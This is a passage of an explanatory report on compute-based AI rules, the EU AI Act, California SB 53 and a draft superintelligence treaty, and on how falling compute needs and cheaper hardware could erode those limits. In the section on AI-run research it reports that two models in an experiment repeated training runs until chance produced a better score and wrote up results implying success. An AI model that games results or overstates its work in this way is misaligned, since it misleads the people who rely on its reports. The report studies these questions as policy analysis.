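# How hardware breakthroughs, efficient algorithms and small groups could defeat compute-based limits on AI

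## What are compute-based AI rules, and what do they assume?

A compute-based AI rule is a law, treaty or proposal that applies to an AI model according to how much computation its developer used to train it. The rule usually sets a single threshold, above which the developer must report the model, test it or accept supervision. The European Union and the state of California have rules of this kind in force, and the United States federal government had one from October 2023 until January 2025. More recently, legislators and researchers worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, have proposed forbidding training above a set amount of computation.

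### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights) that determine which output follows from which input. Training sets those numbers. In the long first phase, pre-training, software runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. In the next phase, post-training, developers fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, cites a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, though that estimate predates the recent heavy spending on reinforcement learning.

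Inference means running the finished model. By Pistillo and colleagues' figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about as much computation as a trillion single inferences. But a popular model serves hundreds of millions of people, so inference over its lifetime can take more computation than training did.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. Many confusions about compute limits come from mixing up the two. Training totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. A limit of 10^26 FLOP allows ten times as much compute as a limit of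 10^25 and a hundred times as much as a limit of 10^24.

Hardware needs its own measure because chips differ in speed. The usual reference is the H100, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP per second, using 16-bit numbers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

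A large training run needs many chips at once, joined in a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even across several places. In practice, a cluster usually sits in one data centre because sending data between distant chips wastes time.

### Why regulators chose compute

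AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a data set or an algorithm, and nobody can take it back after publication. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on this difference. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A government can stop a buyer from obtaining chips, which makes compute "excludable" in the economists' sense. A company can also report the amount of compute as a number, and an inspector can check it.

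Production of AI chips is also easier to monitor because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues, who give these figures, conclude that monitoring production is feasible, but concede that a domestic supply chain is emerging in China.

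Compute limits probably appeal to lawmakers mainly because developers can estimate a training run's total FLOP before it starts, since they have to plan and pay for the run. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit what a model can do, but that no one can confidently predict this before training, so compute is the available proxy. It is a fair proxy because models have tended to grow more capable as developers used more compute to train them. A limit set near the frontier also spares most people, including universities and small firms, because a run at that scale costs millions of dollars.

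Pistillo and colleagues favour compute limits but call them only a filter that should trigger a closer look and that needs a mechanism for updates. They also qualify the claim that compute is easy to measure, because there is no agreed standard for what to count. Researchers' estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The EU adds everything that goes into improving the model before release, including the generation of synthetic training data, and California adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The same model can therefore have two or three different totals, which matters if it is close to the threshold.

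### The limits and their legal status

| Rule | Limit, in training FLOP | Consequence above the limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "high impact capabilities"; duty to notify regulators and further obligations | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties to publish information and report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Duty to report to the federal government | Rescinded January 2025 |
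| US bill S. 2938 | 10^26 | Compulsory federal testing | Proposal |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 | Pause until a new federal regulator is ready | Proposal, in committee |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Prior approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| Same draft treaty | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | Prohibition | Proposal |
| Same draft treaty | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and a place in a monitored facility | Proposal |

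No binding ban on training above a compute limit appears to exist anywhere. The two rules in force cover disclosure and risk management, and a developer that complies may train as large a model as it can afford.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, according to the consolidated text reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The European Commission can also decide to classify a model this way regardless of its compute. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, audio, images or video, and its provider then has documentation duties. Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the EU's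 AI Office. According to the timetable in SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 assigns duties to developers based on both training compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, only if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous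 year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. An earlier California bill with the same 10^26 threshold, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first federal compute-based limit in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on entering office. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a Senate bill that would restore the order's threshold of 10^26 operations with stricter requirements. Systems above the threshold would have to go through a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

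Proposals for bans are newer. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that bills in both the US and the UK sought to ban superintelligent AI. The US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This ban does not depend on compute, but the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI does. The pause would cover systems above 10^25 operations, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill dates from September 2026 and has not left committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

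Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, from November 2025, is the most detailed of the prohibitions and sets by far the lowest limit. It would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because many of them exceed the treaty's limits and have public weights. The treaty would also require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, had fast enough links between them or worked on a task together.

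These limits would constrain AI developers immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed ceiling. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty gives an estimate that about 30 models had passed even 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The limits are deliberately low, to leave a margin for better algorithms. As a result, the treaty covers far smaller equipment than the EU or California has to consider. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory.

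### How long 16 chips would take

The cluster limit and the training limit in the draft treaty belong together. The idea is that anyone with unregistered hardware would need impractically long to complete a forbidden run. The arithmetic is short. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform

16 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second,

and at that rate

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days.

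No real training run sustains its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 1,830 days, or five years, instead of 730 days.

Scher and colleagues also arrive at two years, by another route. They assume 50% utilisation, but with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16, which roughly doubles the speed of an H100. The halving and the doubling cancel out. The choice of number format therefore matters as much as the utilisation does, and the treaty's three training limits look like this for a cluster of exactly 16 H100s:

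| Total to reach | 16-bit, peak speed | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 7 days | 18 days | 9 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 183 days | 91 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 730 days | 1,830 days | 910 days |

So the cluster limit gives decent protection against a forbidden training run from scratch, which would take two and a half to five years. It would be hard to keep a project going and hidden for that long, and the model would be old by the time it was finished. The limit gives much less protection against forbidden post-training, because the same chips could reach the post-training ceiling in three to six months. To enforce that ceiling, the treaty would have to rely on whistleblowers, chip sales records and intelligence work.

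### Three assumptions

Whether they ask for a report or forbid a run, all these rules depend on the same three beliefs about how AI works.

1. Dangerous capability needs more compute than the limit allows.
2. That much compute is scarce and visible.
3. Capability comes from large training runs.

All three assumptions behind these rules have been roughly true of AI over the past decade, but none is guaranteed to hold. Hard-to-predict developments, which forecasters call wild cards, could quickly break any of them.

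One assumption behind compute-based rules is that danger begins above the limit. Better algorithms and training data weaken this assumption by reducing the FLOP needed for a given capability. An entirely different way of building AI that never needed much compute would weaken it further. Lawmakers know the assumption is weak. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that additional legislation may then be needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The EU allows for this uncertainty by letting the Commission designate a model for regulation even if it falls below the compute threshold.

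The lower a compute limit is, the fewer chips a developer needs to reach it, and the harder those chips are to find. A developer who wants to finish training in 90 days, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, needs about 32,500 H100s to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, about 3,250 for the EU's 10^25 and about 325 for the treaty's 10^24. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty below 100. Inspectors may therefore miss a data centre just large enough to reach the treaty's limit. Several developments would make the limits harder to enforce. New hardware could make compute cheap, or put it into devices that nobody counts as AI chips. Distributed training, in which developers train one model on hardware at several sites, could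 remove the need for a single large data centre. A state could also run a hidden project, using its secrecy laws to conceal chips from its treaty partners.

The assumption that capability comes from large training runs fails if a developer can get the capability without doing one. One way is to start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify and which another developer has already paid to train. Another is distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. A third is to use the compute for inference, letting a model work longer on each problem. Rules that add up a developer's fine-tuning cover some of these cases. But the draft treaty's definition of training methods excludes prompting and other methods that do not change a model's weights, and Scher and colleagues say that their framework focuses on preventing training and that controls on inference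 would be more invasive. They saw early signs of a shift towards inference in OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models.

The harm from a broken assumption depends on the kind of rule. If a risky model falls below a reporting limit, the regulator learns about it late, from the press or from an incident, but can still act. The EU and California also deal mostly with companies that want to sell a product and have no reason to hide it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, by contrast, believe it would be a catastrophe if anyone built it even once, so they would consider a limit that works 95% of the time a failure.

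Better algorithms and cheaper chips break different assumptions behind a compute limit, so they weaken it in different ways. Suppose the law forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, and some dangerous capability takes 10^25. If algorithms improve tenfold, the capability takes only 10^24, and a developer can reach it without exceeding the limit. Inspectors could count every chip and read every log without finding a violation. The limit would now be too high to prevent the capability, and someone would have to lower it.

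If chips instead become ten times faster at the same price, the capability still takes 10^25 FLOP and the run is still illegal. H100-equivalents still work as a unit because they measure speed. Each new chip counts as ten H100s, so two exceed the 16-chip limit. But the rules become harder to enforce. At 2025 prices, the 3,250 H100s needed for a 90-day run to 10^25 FLOP cost about $100 million and fill a good part of a data centre. A developer would need only 325 of the new chips, which would cost about $10 million and fit in a space that is much easier to overlook. Lowering the limit would not help inspectors find them. The EU's Article 51 lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend its threshold, but amending it only addresses the algorithmic improvements.

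Hardware and algorithms can improve in the same years, and their effects multiply. A tenfold gain in each would cut the cost of the chips for a training run from $100 million to $1 million, and the law, unless amended, would permit that run.

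## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The compute needed for a given capability probably falls several-fold each year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, guesses in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that developers need about ten times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Other researchers' figures range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold, and all have serious weaknesses. A compute limit would work for a decade if the lowest figures are right, but for little more than a year if the highest are.

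### What the rate measures

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The compute efficiency gain is the compute the capability used to require divided by what it requires now. If it used to take 10^25 FLOP and now takes 2 × 10^24, the gain is 5. A developer can then match the old model with a fifth of the compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would once have taken five times as much. Most papers call this fall in required compute "algorithmic progress". Ho prefers "software progress", because better data may contribute more than better algorithms.

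Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. It is a different rate from frontier progress, which is the gain in capability that leading developers get from a given amount of compute as their methods improve.

Catch-up progress is fairly easy to measure, at least in principle, from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how much compute the methods of 2020 would have needed to produce a model as good as the best of 2026. Nobody has done that training run, so researchers either train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate, or fit a statistical model to the systems that developers have built.

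Catch-up is probably the faster of the two. A follower knows that the capability is possible, often knows roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but, as Ho points out, it does not let a developer go beyond what the stronger model can do.

For a reporting rule such as the EU's, the catch-up rate matters most. Leading developers keep training larger models, and the regulator can use the rate to estimate how soon others can match them below the threshold. If every developer instead complied with a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, the only stronger models to copy would be those that already exist. Catch-up rates from today's competitive industry would then overstate how fast the compute requirement falls. Frontier progress would matter more, because it determines whether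 a new capability could appear for the first time below the limit.

### Two ways to estimate it

The more intuitive method tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability. A researcher picks a capability level, such as a score of 40 on an index that averages several tests, and lists every model that reaches it. The researcher keeps only the models that took less compute than any earlier model on the list, then plots their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The points form a falling line. If the line drops by one power of ten a year, the compute needed is falling tenfold a year. The researcher repeats this for other levels and takes the average or median rate.

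Each line usually passes through only a handful of points, so one unusual model can badly skew it. Epoch AI's Ho gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, OpenAI already had better methods when xAI trained Grok 4. Outsiders also have to estimate most developers' compute, so a method that selects the lowest figure at each capability level will tend to select underestimates.

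The other method is to fit an equation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability score C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The value of k comes from comparing larger and smaller models from the same family, which a developer had trained in the same way. That value was then used to calculate b for every other model and see how fast it rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central estimates were k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

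The weak point in this estimate is k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. Only three model families had enough data to estimate it, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The compute requirement falls about fourfold a year using k from the Llama 2 family alone, and about twentyfold using k from Llama 3.1. A lower k gives a faster fall because more of the improvement must then come from better methods. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models with known compute instead of from families, the rate dropped to about threefold a year.

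An equation can also give a wrong estimate because it has the wrong form. Ho concedes that one of his earlier models assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate might therefore be up to nine times slower than the model's estimate.

### The estimates

For some time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, which means it halved about every eight months. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which covers only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, according to Ho's later review for Epoch AI. The estimate is now historical, because it ends before developers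 began to rely on reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

The Rosetta Stone paper uses newer data and both methods. Its equation gives the sixfold rate, with a range of 1 to 50 depending on the model family. Its line method gives a median of about 10, but the results for different capability levels range from 2 to 400. The results for two neighbouring bands of the capability scale, 0.9 to 1.2 and 1.2 to 1.5, were 3 and 400, a difference that is hard to explain except by noise. Ho and colleagues consider the line method "quite unreliable" and put it in an appendix.

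In December 2025 Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, applied the line method to models from 2023 to 2025. Across capability levels, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The average depends on a few very steep lines, one of which implies a 30,000-fold fall a year. Scher's overall guess, which also draws on other people's work, was a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

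In February 2026, Ho guessed 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho based this guess on the earlier estimates, and it is the only one here meant to account for all of post-training. Ho says the number might change from one day to the next.

Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. It studies the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Contestants must use the same data but can change almost everything else, and they document each record. Gundlach found that nearly all the speedup came from doing fewer operations, so the speedup is a fair measure of compute efficiency. The total gain was about thirtyfold, or 1.6 times a year over the seven years from 2019 to 2026.

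The choice of seven years matters a lot, because the contest itself began in 2024, and a thirtyfold gain in two years would be more than fivefold a year. Gundlach counts from 2019 because the starting design is essentially GPT-2's, and contestants could draw on everything the field had learned since then. This seems reasonable for estimating the long-run rate. The contest also shows how much efficiency a determined group can gain quickly by concentrating on one narrow target, though some of the contestants' tricks would not work on larger models.

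| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5–64× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, equation | Models at the frontier of capability | 6× | 1–50× (by model family) |
| Ho and colleagues, lines | Ten capability bands | 10× (median) | 2–400× (by band) |
| Scher (2025), lines | Models from 2023–2025 | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted average) | Forecast 20×, 2–200× (80% interval) |
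| Ho (2026), judgement | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |
| Gundlach | Small models, 2019–2026, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | None given |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach holds the data fixed and so measures only the gains from better algorithms. Scher compares finished products, so his figures also include gains from buying better data or copying a stronger model.

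Data may be the largest of these factors. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), observes that the Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the much older Llama 2, but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the improvement to the training data. Early developers used web pages with little filtering, while developers now pay experts to write problems and use other models to generate practice material for the tasks people care about. Millidge bases this view on experience in the field and gives no measurements.

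Allowing for data raises Gundlach's estimate of how fast the compute needed falls from a factor of 1.6 a year to about 2.2, but he thinks some of the extra gain came from using data more sensibly, not from better text. For example, OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, when a larger set of fresh text would have worked better.

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. Epoch AI's Ho notes that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs do not look nearly that different. Better data could explain part of the gap. So could scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, because developers made their runs much larger over the same years.

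Distillation makes the measured rate faster because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the final model, not the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold if the teacher's compute is left out. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes distilled models from its main estimate. Scher includes them, which is the better choice for a regulator who wants to know how much compute the next developer will need, since that developer can usually distill from a stronger model too. The choice may not matter much, because companies rarely say which models they distilled. When Ho and colleagues added the known distilled models back, their rate hardly changed.

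Post-training also reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. According to Ho's review, early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a fortyfold fall in a year. But the newer model reasons at such length that it costs more to run despite being smaller, so some of the apparent saving in training has moved to inference.

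Test scores can also mislead. Developers tune models to do well on well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. Both problems have affected newer models more, making them look more efficient than they are. Ho thinks this justifies lowering the estimated efficiency gains only slightly, since the improvements carry over to other tasks to some extent.

Finally, there is little data on these trends, and that is unlikely to change. Leading developers seldom disclose their training compute, and they publish even less about post-training, where much of the recent progress has been.

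One comparison avoids several of these problems because people know roughly what both models cost. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the largest GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, a program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that roughly 6× came from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP. Together they account for a 40× reduction, or about 1.7× a year over seven years. Byrnes stresses that he is not an expert and did not check the breakdown in detail. He thinks learning algorithms alone have improved by only about 30% a year since 2018, leaving aside two big changes in how developers design and scale models.

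This is far below tenfold, but the model is tiny by current standards and involved little of the post-training that drives recent scores. Another of Ho's examples gives an intermediate gain of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does much better on a test of general knowledge.

A rate of 1.6 is too slow for a regulator to plan around, because real competitors won't keep their data fixed. A rate of 60 is probably too fast, because it depends on a few steep lines. A rate between 3 and 20 fits most of the evidence for developers who have good data and access to stronger models. Ho's guess of 10 is a sensible middle value, but relying on any single number in that range would be unwise.

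### How long a limit lasts

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it will be C ÷ g^t. The capability comes within a limit of L FLOP when C ÷ g^t = L. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(C/L) ÷ ln(g)

If the capability takes 100 times as much compute as the limit allows, ln(C/L) is 4.6. At a yearly gain of 3, ln(g) is 1.1, so the limit lasts 4.2 years. The table applies the formula to a capability that first appears in a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

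| Limit | Gap (C/L) | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 10 | 4.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 10^24 (draft treaty's ban) | 100 | 9.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^22 (draft treaty's monitoring) | 10,000 | 19.6 years | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

A stricter limit gains less time than one might expect, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the reduction. Making the limit ten times lower adds about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and one year if it falls tenfold, whatever the starting limit.

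The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a little over two years ago. By the same formula, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP then would now take about 3 × 10^24 at Gundlach's rate, 8 × 10^23 if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and 5 × 10^22 if it fell tenfold. All three figures are below the Act's threshold, and a model trained with the smallest amount would not even meet the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model.

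In the formula, C is the compute that the capability needs, but we can observe only how much the first developer used. Companies racing to be first have little reason to minimise the compute they use. If the first developer used ten times as much as necessary, an apparent hundredfold gap between C and the limit is actually tenfold. With the compute needed falling threefold a year, the limit would then last 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

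The formula also describes the most efficient developer. Record-setting models come from skilled teams, and a group without their methods or data will need more compute for the same result. A regulator worried about a rogue group can therefore expect somewhat more time than the formula gives, unless the methods are public or the group can start from someone else's model.

Treating g as constant is also a simplification, because progress comes in jumps and some kinds reach a limit. Byrnes points out that a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and that a number cannot take up less than one bit. These facts limit the speed of a run rather than its FLOP count, but nobody knows how much further algorithms and data can improve.

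The compute counted under the law can fall more slowly than research papers suggest. The EU's total includes compute used to generate synthetic data, so a model that appears to need thirty times less compute in a paper may show a much smaller reduction in a filing with the AI Office. On the other hand, a developer can reach a capability by using more compute for inference, which C doesn't include.

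Every estimate concerns test scores in subjects like mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The largest omission is the capabilities regulators fear, which are helping with weapons and escaping human control. No one has measured how fast the compute needed for these falls, and it could fall more slowly or more quickly than the compute needed for a given test score.

### Will AI-run research speed up the fall?

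People made nearly all of the efficiency gains in these estimates. If AI systems can do the same research, g could rise.

So far AI models are poor at inventing new methods by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two leading models had to find a method as good as a recent human invention, a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the technique, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older ideas. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups implied that they had succeeded.

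Newer models that had probably seen the original paper during training still did not fully match it, so implementing a good idea was a problem as well as coming up with one. The experiment covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

Other tests had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports two case studies in which AI agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and they did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

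METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried six models on the NanoGPT speedrun. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each could spend up to $10,000, starting from a version that contestants had already optimised heavily. The best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR very roughly estimates that human contestants spend $2,500 of labour for each 1%, so $10,000 would have paid for about 4%. Human contestants have also made larger single gains, such as the new training algorithm Muon, which cut the time by 21% in October 2024, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*.

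But AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

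This is the best available evidence that AI is already raising the rate, but it is shaky. Lorica notes that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the argument. Anthropic's reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, some of the gains will take a while to reach anyone else.

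Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but the company's overall progress only doubled. Perhaps the staff overestimate the benefit, or something other than their own work, such as compute for experiments, limits how fast the company progresses.

The models that do this work are improving quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues track the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that real research is messier than such tests. He cites OpenAI's internal data,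 in which the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend implied. Both can be true, but Naam's point is important for compute efficiency because inventing a better training method is among the messier kinds of work.

If efficiency research went twice as fast, developers would make two years of progress in one, so g would become g². Threefold a year would become ninefold, and tenfold would become a hundredfold. A limit would last half as long. With a hundredfold gap, it would last 2.1 years instead of 4.2 if g started at three, and one year instead of two if g started at ten. METR's result does not directly show how fast efficiency research is going, since it measures capability at a single company. But capability also depends on compute, so if compute growth did not accelerate, the contribution of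 better methods must have more than doubled to double the total.

Some researchers expect a feedback loop in which better AI does better research and so produces still better AI. The loop would accelerate if doubling the total research effort more than doubled efficiency, because each round of improvement would then supply more than enough extra research capacity for the next. If efficiency less than doubled, the loop would die out. According to Epoch AI's Ho, some estimates of the efficiency gain are above this threshold and others are below it. The estimates also don't account for the possibility that many efficiency gains appear only when developers use more training compute, which would hold back a loop that had plenty of AI researchers but no more chips. Phil Trammell adds, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of AI researchers might be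 held up by the difficulty of dividing the work and combining the results.

Ho doubts there will be an explosive acceleration, but he gives about a 15% chance that, once AI automates AI research, efficiency will improve by a factor of 100,000 in one year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP in January would then take 10^21 by December, a tenth of the lowest level at which even the draft treaty would require permission.

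## Do efficiency gains reach those who train at small scale?

Efficiency gains only partly reach those who train at small scale. Since 2017, most of the gain from better network designs has gone to developers with large training runs, while better data seems to help small runs at least as much as large ones. This matters to regulators because a ban on large runs stops training compute from growing. If efficiency gains depend on that growth, the ban would also slow the progress that makes it less effective over time.

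### Scale-dependent and scale-independent improvements

A scale-independent improvement cuts the compute needed by the same factor for every training run, while a scale-dependent one cuts it by a factor that grows with the size of the run. Suppose method A always cuts compute fourfold. Method B gives no reduction in a run of 10^18 FLOP, a twofold reduction at 10^19, a fourfold reduction at 10^20, and keeps doubling with each further tenfold increase in size.

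| FLOP needed with the old method | With method A | With method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^17 (gain of 4) | 10^18 (no gain) |
| 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^19 (gain of 4) | 2.5 × 10^19 (gain of 4) |
| 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^21 (gain of 4) | 6.3 × 10^20 (gain of 16) |
| 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 (gain of 4) | 1.6 × 10^22 (gain of 64) |

A laboratory limited to 10^18 FLOP would have no reason to adopt method B, but for a company replacing a run of 10^24 FLOP, B would be 16 times as efficient as method A.

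Whether a method behaves like A or B depends on how fast a model's errors fall as compute grows. Researchers usually measure errors by the loss, which is high when the model predicts the next word badly. Some loss always remains, and the rest tends to follow a power law, k × C^(−α), where C is the training compute. Let the old method have the constants k₁ and α₁, and the new one k₂ and α₂. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some loss, the new method reaches it with less compute by a factor of

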